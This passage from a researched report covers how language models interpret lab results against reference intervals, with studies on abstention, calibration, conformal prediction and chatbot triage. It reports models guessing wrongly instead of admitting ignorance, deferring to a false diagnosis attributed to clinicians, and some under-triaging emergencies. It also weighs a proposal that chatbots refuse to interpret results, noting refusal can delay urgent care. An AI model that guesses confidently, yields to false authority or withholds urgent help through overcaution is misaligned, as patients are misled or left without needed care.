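| Count matching readings | 78.6% | 62.2% | 82.6% | 71.6% |

When the researchers varied the wording, abbreviations and missing units caused most of the extra errors. For nearly all models, the hardest comparison was finding the first reading below a threshold. These tasks involve up to 50 sets of readings, so the scores don't show that a current model would misread one result against one range. Newer models probably also do better. But the researchers computed the correct answers with a program, and a developer can use the same kind of program in the tool.

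Code can also apply decision limits that come with conditions, such as the second abnormal result needed to diagnose diabetes. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) turned three guidelines into decision trees. At each branch, GPT-4o answers a yes-or-no question about the patient. Ordinary code counts the answers, applies rules such as "at least two of three", and records every step. The system chose the right pathway more reliably for prostate cancer (F1 of 0.77) than for headache (0.47). Deng and colleagues attribute this partly to the prostate guideline's use of measurable laboratory tests. The cases were synthetic. People also had to check the trees, because the model sometimes miscounted the criteria when building them.

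Code applies a table consistently even when the table is bad. *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel* describes a rule-based program that comments on blood results. Flags from reference intervals alone missed 70% of cases with a particular pattern of triglycerides and HDL cholesterol, because the intervals were wide compared with the decision limits in guidelines. A single guideline rule covered more of the pattern. The table therefore needs separate columns for reference intervals and decision limits.

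### Estimating an interval from the patient's history

Shah and colleagues developed NORMA, a model that combines a patient's past results with population data to produce a reference interval for that patient. They trained it on 3.4 million series of results, and it covers 30 common blood tests.

The model receives the patient's age and sex, the name of the test, and every earlier result with its timing. Each result also has a label of low, normal or high according to the ordinary population interval. The software then requests a prediction of the next result on the assumption that it will be normal by that interval. In one version, NORMA returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the personal interval is

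μ − 1.96σ to μ + 1.96σ.

Assuming that the next result will be normal keeps the estimate tied to the healthy population. An interval calculated only from the patient's past results would make a long-standing illness look normal.

Purely personal intervals also tend to be too narrow. Suppose a healthy person's results follow a bell curve, and a laboratory sets limits two standard deviations either side of the average of five past results. About 14% of that person's future results would fall outside, instead of the intended 5%, because five results give a poor estimate of the spread. With 30 results, the figure is about 6%.

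Shah and colleagues compared the three kinds of interval in three groups of patients.

| Group | Flagged by population interval | Flagged by NORMA | Flagged by purely personal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, Israel | 29.6% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| Surgical patients, South Korea | 35.1% | 42.5% | 57.0% |
| Intensive care patients, United States | 50.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 68%" comes from intensive care, where population intervals already flagged half of the results. The researchers also counted every result outside the population interval as abnormal under the other two methods, so those methods could not flag fewer results than the population interval did. A fairer comparison includes only results within the population interval. Of those, purely personal intervals flagged 27% to 37%, and NORMA flagged 9% to 14%.

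NORMA's extra flags were more closely associated with death than those from personal intervals. Of every 100 outpatients whom the population interval called normal but NORMA flagged, 30 died during up to ten years of follow-up, compared with 24 of every 100 flagged by personal intervals. But NORMA was no better than population intervals at predicting deaths overall. Given two outpatients, a model based on NORMA's flags ranked their risk in the right order 75.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for a model based on population-interval flags. Nobody has yet tested in a trial whether NORMA improves care.

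A more basic limitation is that NORMA needs a population interval to start from, so it can't create an interval for a test that has none. Shah and colleagues took theirs from the ABIM list, so the estimate doesn't reflect the patient's own laboratory. It also doesn't account for pregnancy, medicines or other illnesses. NORMA may be useful for refining a known interval in a patient with a long record.

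### When the supplied range conflicts with the model's own

A supplied range will sometimes differ from the one the model learned in training. The model should normally use the laboratory's range, because the range it recalls may change from one answer to the next, as Meyer and colleagues found. But if the supplied range contains a mistake, a model that uses it will repeat the mistake.

Models tend to follow medical evidence in the prompt even when it is absurd. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models whether the treatment worked. Without the reports, the models sometimes recognised that the treatment was implausible. With them, the models mostly drew the same conclusions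 as for the real treatment, and did so confidently. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, no model answered "uncertain" much more often for the false treatments than for the real ones, with average increases always below 13 percentage points. Models could therefore easily accept a reference limit that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Models can fail in the opposite way when they grade answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to quiz questions with wrong ones and instructed models to grade by the wrong ones. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it kept relying on what it had learned in training. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A clinic that grades with an older model can't assume that the model will apply the clinic's intervals.

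Neither experiment used reference ranges, so it is hard to say how often either failure would occur with them. The altered-interval prompt described earlier can test this directly for a particular tool.

Some researchers want the software to weigh the model's internal knowledge against outside evidence. *CLEAR* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the two conflicted in 19.2% of cases. The model was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the evidence in 52.6%, so always trusting one of them would have been little better than chance. CLEAR therefore collects separate answers from the model's internal knowledge, local documents and a live search, checks whether they agree, and searches again if it can't resolve a conflict. This makes sense for general medical questions but is less suitable for a laboratory's own reference interval, which is much more likely to be right for that laboratory's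 results than the model's internal knowledge.

Giving the model several ranges and letting it choose is risky too. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on biomedical questions and found that swapping the order of a correct document and one that contradicted it changed both the models' answers and their stated confidence. A developer should set the priority of the ranges in code, so that the model receives one range for each purpose, with its source. The second-source check described earlier can run in the same code.

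| Conflict | Likely reason | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| The limits differ by a factor of 10 or 1,000 | Different units, or a wrong unit | Convert if both units are certain, otherwise stop and ask |
| The laboratory's upper limit is 4.0 and a published one is 4.5 | Different method or population | Use the laboratory's limit |
| The report gives a general adult range, but the patient is pregnant | The report ignores pregnancy | Look for the laboratory's range for pregnancy, then a published one, and name the source |
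| A result is within the reference interval but beyond a decision limit | The two values serve different purposes | Use the decision limit for the diagnosis, and mention the interval |

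## What a model should say when no suitable reference value exists

When a tool has searched every source and found no reference value that fits the patient, it can refuse to interpret the result, ask for more information, describe the result without classifying it, compare it with the patient's earlier results, or explain how the classification depends on the threshold. The developer should set rules for this choice in advance, because without them language models choose inconsistently.

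| Answer | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to interpret | Plausible limits differ so much that most results could be normal or abnormal | Troponin I measured by an unknown method |
| Ask for more | The user probably knows a fact that would settle the question | A result without the patient's sex |
| Describe without classifying | Nobody has collected norms | A child's raw score on a new language test |
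| Compare with earlier results | The patient has taken the same test before, by the same method | Two creatinine results from one laboratory |
| Answer conditionally | Several published thresholds are plausible | A memory test with norms only from other countries |

A model can decline to interpret a number and still help. For example, someone with chest pain and a troponin result needs emergency care whatever the number is, and the model should tell them so.

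A description has to avoid words that imply a classification. For example, a model should write "she repeated 11 of the 16 words correctly" rather than "she repeated only 11", because "only" implies that 11 is low.

Comparing a patient with their own past requires another kind of reference data, on how much one person's results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose a person's scores on a memory test vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5 = 2.1, and only a change of more than 1.96 × 2.1 = 4.2 points is unlikely to be chance. A fall from 22 to 18 is just under that threshold. People also tend to do better the second time they take a memory test, which can hide a real decline.

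### A memory test with three published samples

Conditional answers need the most preparation. Suppose a clinic uses a memory test that has no norms for its patients' language and schooling. Three samples of healthy people from elsewhere are available, and the clinic counts a z-score of −1.5 or lower as abnormal.

| Sample | Mean | Standard deviation | Cut-off score | z-score for 18 | z-score for 14 |
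|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 3 | 20.5 | −2.33 | −3.67 |
| B | 23 | 4 | 17 | −1.25 | −2.25 |
| C | 21 | 3.5 | 15.75 | −0.86 | −2.00 |

A score of 18 is abnormal by sample A and normal by the other two. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 1% of healthy people in sample A would score 18 or lower, compared with 11% in sample B and 20% in sample C. The tool could write: "A score of 18 is low compared with one of three published groups and ordinary compared with the other two. None of them closely matches you, so this score alone cannot show whether your memory is impaired."

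A score of 14 is abnormal by all three, and the tool should say so plainly. Hedging here would hide a useful finding.

Ordinary code can sort every possible score in advance:

| Score | Abnormal by | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or lower | A, B and C | Abnormal by every available sample |
| 16 or 17 | A and B | Depends on the sample |
| 18 to 20 | A | Depends on the sample |
| 21 or higher | None | Normal by every available sample |

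Going by the majority of the samples would be a mistake. A score of 17 is abnormal by two of the three, but if the patient most resembles sample C, the other two are irrelevant. Averaging the samples is no better, because the average mean of 23 and average standard deviation of 3.5 give a cut-off of 17.75, and the tool would then call 18 normal without mentioning that the samples disagree.

The model can sometimes resolve the disagreement by asking the user a question. If sample A consisted of university graduates and the patient left school at 14, the clinic has a good reason to drop sample A, and a score of 18 is then normal by both remaining samples. Dropping any one of the samples would not change the interpretation of a score of 14.

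A score that is abnormal by all three published samples could still be normal for the patient's own population, which might score lower than any of them. With a standard deviation of 3.5, a score of 14 would be normal if healthy people like the patient averaged less than 14 + 1.5 × 3.5 = 19.25. That is nearly two points below the lowest published mean, but people with very little schooling could average that low. The tool should therefore write "abnormal by all three published samples" and leave the diagnosis to a fuller assessment.

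The clinic also has to finalize the list of samples before it sees any results. Each added sample can widen but never narrow the range of scores that get the answer "it depends", and a long enough list would make the tool useless.

### Should a chatbot refuse without an interval?

After measuring how much ChatGPT's recalled reference intervals varied, Meyer and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, which is to train chatbots to refuse to interpret laboratory results when the user has not supplied the reference interval. They would also restrict such chatbots to health professionals and discourage patients from using them for their own results. They argue that the variation exceeds the errors laboratories normally tolerate, and that patients often leave the interval out.

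The rule is easy for a developer to test, and a refusal prompts the user to look for the reference interval, which is usually printed beside the result. If the result is borderline, a short delay does little harm.

The rule works badly when a result is far outside any plausible range. Laboratories put the upper limit for potassium in the blood at roughly 5.0 to 5.5 millimoles per litre. A result of 7.5 is well above all of these limits, and potassium that high can stop the heart. Knowing the interval used by the patient's laboratory would not change that interpretation, and a chatbot that withholds its answer until the patient finds it could delay urgent care. The result may be falsely high, because red cells that burst in the sample tube release potassium, but the patient still needs an urgent repeat test.

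The evidence supporting the proposal is also weakest for such results. By the earlier calculation, a model with typical variation would almost never call a result normal if it was 50% above the average limit. The risk of this error was higher for the less steady tests, so refusal is easier to defend for tumour markers and other poorly standardized tests.

The study also tested only three older models on one invented patient, which is a narrow basis for a general rule. Meyer and colleagues say that patients with kidney or liver disease might get even less consistent intervals, which would strengthen their case. But they did not compare a chatbot that refuses with one that answers, so the study doesn't show which would leave patients better off. Someone who gets a refusal may also ask another chatbot.

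A better rule would depend on where the result falls relative to published limits. The developer stores the lowest and highest limits that reputable sources give for each test. If the result is beyond all of them, the tool reports this and advises how quickly to act. If it is beyond some but not all of them, the tool requests the reference interval or gives a conditional answer. If it is within every published interval, the tool can report that after checking whether a separate decision limit applies. The tool must confirm the unit before making any of these comparisons. The rule also produces refusals where they make sense, because the stored limits for a test like troponin I are so far apart that few results lie beyond them all.

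### How often current models guess

A model that reliably admitted ignorance would need fewer rules. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a general knowledge test from an independent testing firm, measures how often models answer wrongly when they should have admitted that they did not know. The firm calls this the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

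In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

The rate's denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The comparison is clearer in answers per 100 questions. The figures for Opus 5.5 follow from its rate and its net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong).

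| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% |

Opus 5.5 gave about seven more right answers than Carbon and about 12 more wrong ones. Carbon's behaviour is better when a model recalls a reference interval from memory, because a user can see that an answer is missing but can't tell a wrong interval from a right one.

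These rates are a poor guide to laboratory work, though, because they combine all six of the test's subject areas, and health is only one of them. A model may reliably give the correct interval for sodium and still guess at obscure questions about law. The rates also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, and two months later its successor's rate was 59%. A clinic should measure the rate on its own tests by asking the model for intervals that don't exist as well as ones that do.

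### Getting a model to abstain

Tests on medical questions suggest that models rarely abstain unless the prompt gives that option. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even highly accurate models often answered multiple-choice questions when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain consistently helped, while using larger models or more elaborate prompts made little difference.

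The wording of the option to abstain also matters. The *CLEAR* benchmark, which is separate from the retrieval system of the same name, gave 17 models medical questions without the correct answer among the choices, so abstaining was always right. The models abstained most often when the option was a rejection of the answers offered, less often when it was "I don't know", and least often when it was a request for help. When the only choices were one wrong answer and a request for help, they asked for help 36% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

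Abstention also complicates the measurement of accuracy. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested seven models on 1,035 written cases. For n cases with c correct diagnoses and b abstentions, they report three figures:

accuracy over all cases = c / n

abstention rate = b / n

accuracy when the model answers = c / (n − b)

A vendor can raise the last figure by making the model abstain more often, so a buyer needs all three figures. The next table scales three of the published results to 1,000 cases. Each arrow points from the result without an abstain option to the result with one.

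| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 647 → 614 | 353 → 267 | 119 | 64.7% → 69.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 759 → 729 | 241 → 218 | 53 | 75.9% → 77.0% |
| Med42-8B | 505 → 462 | 495 → 498 | 40 | 50.5% → 48.1% |

For MedGemma-27B, the option removed 86 wrong diagnoses but also 33 right ones. GPT-5-mini also became more accurate when it answered, but it lost 30 right diagnoses and avoided only 23 wrong ones. Med42-8B lost 43 right diagnoses and avoided no wrong ones.

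Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong diagnosis is. Suppose a right diagnosis is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong diagnosis −k. The option then helps if

k × (wrong diagnoses avoided) > right diagnoses lost.

For MedGemma-27B, k has to exceed 33/86, or about 0.4, and for GPT-5-mini, 30/23, or about 1.3. Many clinicians would accept both thresholds, since a wrong diagnosis can easily do more harm than a right one does good.

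Every case in ROUNDS had a correct answer, and the prompt told the models not to abstain just because a case was difficult. Some of the lost diagnoses may therefore reflect unnecessary caution. That caution would be less of a problem where no reference value exists and no classification is justified. These models are also small or older. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was tested on only 50 of the cases and never abstained, although 16% of its answers were wrong.

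Abstention also did not protect the models well from bad advice. When a message attributed a wrong diagnosis to experienced clinicians, GPT-5-mini abandoned 159 correct diagnoses. It replaced 116 of them with wrong ones and abstained on only 43.

It is therefore safer to let software decide when to withhold a classification. If the table of reference values has no suitable row, the program can remove "normal" and "abnormal" from the permitted answers, and the model only has to explain why it can't classify the result.

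### Why stated confidence can mislead

Another option is to ask the model how sure it is and show only confident answers. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. To check, a clinic can collect 100 answers that the model gave with 90% confidence. Allowing for chance, a well-calibrated model would usually get between 84 and 96 of them right, so if only 75 are right, the model is overconfident.

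A model can rank patients well and still give poor probabilities. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) studied 175 patients with bleeding in the brain at a Japanese hospital. GPT-5 received each patient's clinical data and scans and estimated the probability that the patient would die or leave hospital with at least moderate disability. It rated a patient who had one of these outcomes as higher risk than a patient who didn't 85% of the time. A statistical model trained on the hospital's own patients did equally well.

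But GPT-5's probabilities tended to be too low. Checking how well it ranks patients cannot detect this, because halving every probability leaves their order unchanged. Repeating the prompt would not have detected it either, because GPT-5 gave nearly the same probabilities over five runs (an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). Adding the statistical model's estimate to the prompt corrected part of the bias, so outside data helped here much as a supplied reference interval does.

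The study was about prognosis and used GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, so a current model interpreting blood tests may err in the other direction or hardly at all. A clinic has to check calibration on its own task, using prompts that lack the same information as its real ones, because a model that is well calibrated with reference intervals may be overconfident without them.

### A set of diagnoses with a guaranteed hit rate

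Conformal prediction is a way to get a guarantee from a model whose probabilities are unreliable. The tool returns a set of possible diagnoses, and the method ensures that the set contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. It works in four steps:

1. Collect patients with known diagnoses whom the developer did not use to build the model.
2. For each patient, record the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
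3. For each diagnosis, sort the scores of its n patients and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose score is at or below its cut-off.

With 99 patients, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.80, the tool keeps the disease in the set whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 20%. If a new patient with the disease is like the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, though poor probabilities make the sets larger.

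The argument requires the new patient to be like the earlier ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the patients arrived carries no information. Missing reference values can easily break this assumption. If the clinic calculated the cut-offs from prompts that included the reference interval, the guarantee does not hold for users who leave it out. Nor does it hold if the new patients come from another country or the developer updates the model. The guarantee is also an average over many patients, so the set for any one patient may have a much lower chance of being right.

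In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried the method on records of 3,434 people in Canada. Of these, 2,853 had Parkinson's disease, 171 had one of several similar disorders, called atypical parkinsonism, and 410 were healthy. The typical participant's record lacked about three-quarters of the entries that the models could have used. The researchers used statistical models, not language models.

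| | One diagnosis | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis given or included, all records | 89.3% | 93.4% |
| Right diagnosis given or included, atypical group | 10.3% | 98.1% |
| Average number of diagnoses, out of three | 1 | 1.85 |

Giving everyone a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease would have scored 83.1%, so 89.3% is only a modest improvement. The single diagnosis was wrong for nine out of ten people in the atypical group, while the sets nearly always included the right one. But the sets contained nearly two of the three possible diagnoses on average, and a set of all three would always include the right diagnosis without helping the doctor. When the researchers merged the sets from 21 analyses with different models and assumptions about the missing data, about 99% included the right diagnosis, but the average size rose to 2.29.

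Small groups are another difficulty. Each set of cut-offs relied on only about 34 people with atypical parkinsonism. With a target of 95%, the usual rule sets the cut-off at the highest of the 34 scores, so one unusual patient determines it. A clinic that treats a rare disease may have too few patients for a useful set.

For the memory test, a set containing both "impaired" and "unimpaired" would mean "it depends". To produce such a set, the clinic would need its own patients with known diagnoses. If the clinic also had enough healthy people, it could calculate norms directly.

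### Putting the uncertainty into words

An answer can still mislead if it expresses uncertainty in vague words. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots what percentages words such as "rare" and "likely" meant. They compared the replies with averages from earlier studies of people and with the European Commission's definitions of such words for the side effects of medicines.

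| Word | People | European Commission | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Possible | 43.3% | None | 30.0% | 13.8%, 55.5% |
| Common | 58.7% | 1–10% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Likely | 71.9% | None | 69.1% | 66.8%, 74.2% |
| Very likely | 84.3% | None | 82.2% | 77.0%, 90.0% |

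The chatbots agreed fairly well on "likely" and "very likely" but not on "possible" or "common". Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were closer to ordinary readers than to the official definitions. This is true for most of the words, but Claude's 16.5% for "common" was closer to the top of the official range than to the public's average. In a leaflet, a "rare" side effect is one that affects at most one person in 1,000, but the chatbots' average estimate for "rare" was one in 24.

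These percentages come from a version of the test that required a number. When a number was optional, ChatGPT and Gemini gave none in 93% of replies, Grok in 76% and Claude in 31%. Anxious wording in the question raised the odds of getting no number more than fourfold, and a severe condition raised them threefold, so the people with most reason to want a number were less likely to get one. The test dates from March 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

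A tool can avoid the problem by stating the number and the group it refers to. For the patient who scored 18 on the memory test, it could write that about 11 in 100 healthy people in sample B score that low. It must not turn this into an 89% chance of disease, because the 11% describes only healthy people.

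## Use by patients

Patients in the United States often see their test results before a doctor has looked at them, because federal law requires health organisations to release results immediately. Those who can't reach their doctor increasingly ask a chatbot.

KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* (2025) describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee who had routine blood work in July 2025. Her doctor wrote the next day that the tests were fine overall, but the report listed high carbon dioxide and a low anion gap. While Miller waited for an explanation, she put the results into Anthropic's Claude, which reported nothing alarming. Four weeks later, after a couple of messages, her doctor ordered repeat blood work and an extra test that Miller had suggested. The results were normal.

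Laboratories calculate the anion gap from other results:

anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate

The anion gap formula subtracts bicarbonate, which makes up nearly all of the "carbon dioxide" on a routine blood report, so a high carbon dioxide result lowers the gap by itself. Miller's two abnormal results may therefore have been a single finding. Some laboratories also add potassium to the formula, which raises the gap by about 4. A gap of 7 without potassium is about 11 with it, so a chatbot that uses the reference interval for the wrong formula can call a normal result low.

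### Where information drops out

Patients who ask about their results online leave out more than the reference interval. According to *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (2024), they tend to ask about particular values, terms or causes, and only some mention their symptoms, medicines or medical history. The next table shows how a result gets from the doctor's order to the chatbot's answer.

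| Stage | What can drop out | What the product can do |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the test | The reason for it | Ask why the doctor ordered it |
| Nurse takes the sample | Fasting, recent illness, medicines | Ask only if this test depends on them |
| Portal shows the result | The method, or a range for the patient's age and sex | Ask for the laboratory's name and the facts that change the range |
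| Patient copies the result | Interval, unit, earlier results | Accept a picture, and ask for anything missing |
| Patient describes the problem | Symptoms and when they began | Ask about warning signs before interpreting the number |
| Patient reads the answer | How soon to act | Put the recommended action and its timing first |

A screenshot of test results keeps the number, unit and reference interval together if all three are on the screen, but it rarely includes the reason for the test. Adam Rodman, a Boston internist, told KFF Health News about a patient who uploaded a screenshot of his hospital results to ChatGPT to prepare for an appointment.

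Asking for more information also raises privacy concerns. Patient advocates advise people to remove their names and Social Security numbers before pasting in a record. A tool doesn't need either to choose a reference interval, so it can ask for the patient's age, sex and laboratory and explain why it needs them.

### How many people ask, and what the products are for

In January 2026, OpenAI said that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or roughly 200 million people, asked a health question each week, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026). Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites a daily figure from OpenAI of more than 40 million people.

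In a 2024 poll, about 16% of US adults reported consulting a chatbot for health advice at least monthly, as Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* (2026). The share is probably higher now. This figure covers health questions of every kind, so it doesn't show how many people enter a laboratory result, or how many of those include the reference interval.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Users can upload medical records and connect apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI said in a news release that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. Such disclaimers can affect whether medical device rules apply, but they don't stop people from asking what a result means. Telling someone with a blood glucose of 320 mg/dL how soon to see a doctor also requires interpreting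 that result, even if the product isn't intended for diagnosis.

Data from a watch can come with even less context than a laboratory result. Brands differ in how they calculate heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. Watches also estimate aerobic fitness from pulse and movement, whereas many published norms come from exercise tests that measure oxygen directly. If a user asks for a grade, the model has to choose the norms, and the user may never learn which ones it used. A product should name the norms and check that they suit the device, or describe only how the user's readings have changed.

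### A randomized trial with the public

The best evidence on what people do with a chatbot's advice comes from the randomized trial that Raman and colleagues used as an example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

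Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

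The models did well on the conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, and less well on what to do.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In all three groups that used a language model, fewer than 34.5% of participants' responses named a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of the model users' responses named a relevant condition, the control group's rate would be about 47%. No group with a model differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right action. Overall, 43% of responses chose the right action, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

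Information was lost in both directions between users and language models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the user never added any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario, for example, did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones from the models' suggestions. When a model had named a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time or more.

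Two people described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues fairly call this inconsistent, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the main warning signs of such a bleed. A doctor would have asked about this, and a product can do the same.

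The models were from 2024 and the participants were acting out an illness, so the percentages may not apply to worried patients using a current chatbot. Newer models may ask more questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well it performs with a user.

A developer can't settle this just by having another language model play the patient. When the researchers tried that, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. The simulated patient in the MedClarify experiment described earlier may also be a poor substitute for real patients.

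### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

A second study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), tested a product that patients use, but with written cases instead of patients. It measured triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 60 short cases and ran 16 variants of each in ChatGPT Health between 9 and 11 January 2026, producing 960 answers. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, added an obstacle to getting care, or added a remark such as a friend playing down the symptoms.

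ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. When emergency care was the only right answer, it chose something less urgent 33 times out of 64 (52%). This figure made headlines, but it comes from only two illnesses: asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health got all of them right.

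| Emergency | Too low, with results and vital signs | Too low, with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Counting all six illnesses gives 33 errors in 192 answers, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies in real life, because the cases weren't chosen to match what users ask. A reviewer of the Ramaswamy study also pointed out that the variants had little effect on most answers, so the 960 prompts tested far fewer than 960 different situations.

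The ketoacidosis errors are the most relevant to reference values. All five occurred in the version that included laboratory results, which the prompt labelled as having "units and reference ranges". ChatGPT Health identified early ketoacidosis in some of these answers but treated the normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. It misjudged the urgency despite having the reference ranges. Ketoacidosis isn't safe to leave until the next day, even when creatinine is normal.

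In the asthma case, the patient's blood carbon dioxide pressure was 46 mmHg, just above the usual upper limit of 45. But people having an asthma attack breathe fast, which should push carbon dioxide below normal. A value near 45 can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately. The usual reference interval comes from people who are breathing comfortably, so it makes the result look less serious than it is.

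Overall, accuracy in the cases with one right answer rose from 55% to 78% when test results, vital signs and examination findings were included. The gain was largest for patients who could safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health sent 61 of 64 of them to a doctor when it had only symptoms and history, but 22 when it also had the clinical data.

Information that patients add to a prompt could also change the answer. When two adjacent answers were acceptable, the remark about the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Laboratory results could affect whether the answer included a message directing users to a crisis line. In one case of suicidal thoughts, this message appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt had no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included them. Another case showed the opposite tendency, so the message seems to have been unreliable.

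### Did the forced letter cause the errors?

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect typical use of ChatGPT Health. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) made the objection more precise by pointing out that the study's prompt instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, ask no clarifying questions and answer with a single letter.

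They first tested five models on an asthma case of their own. Three of the models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered answer, and in every run when they could answer freely. This suggested that the answer format, not the models' ability, caused the failure, as an early version of the paper argued.

The researchers then ran the 60 original cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the case and the form of the answer separately. The result was more complicated. The last column covers the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

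| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

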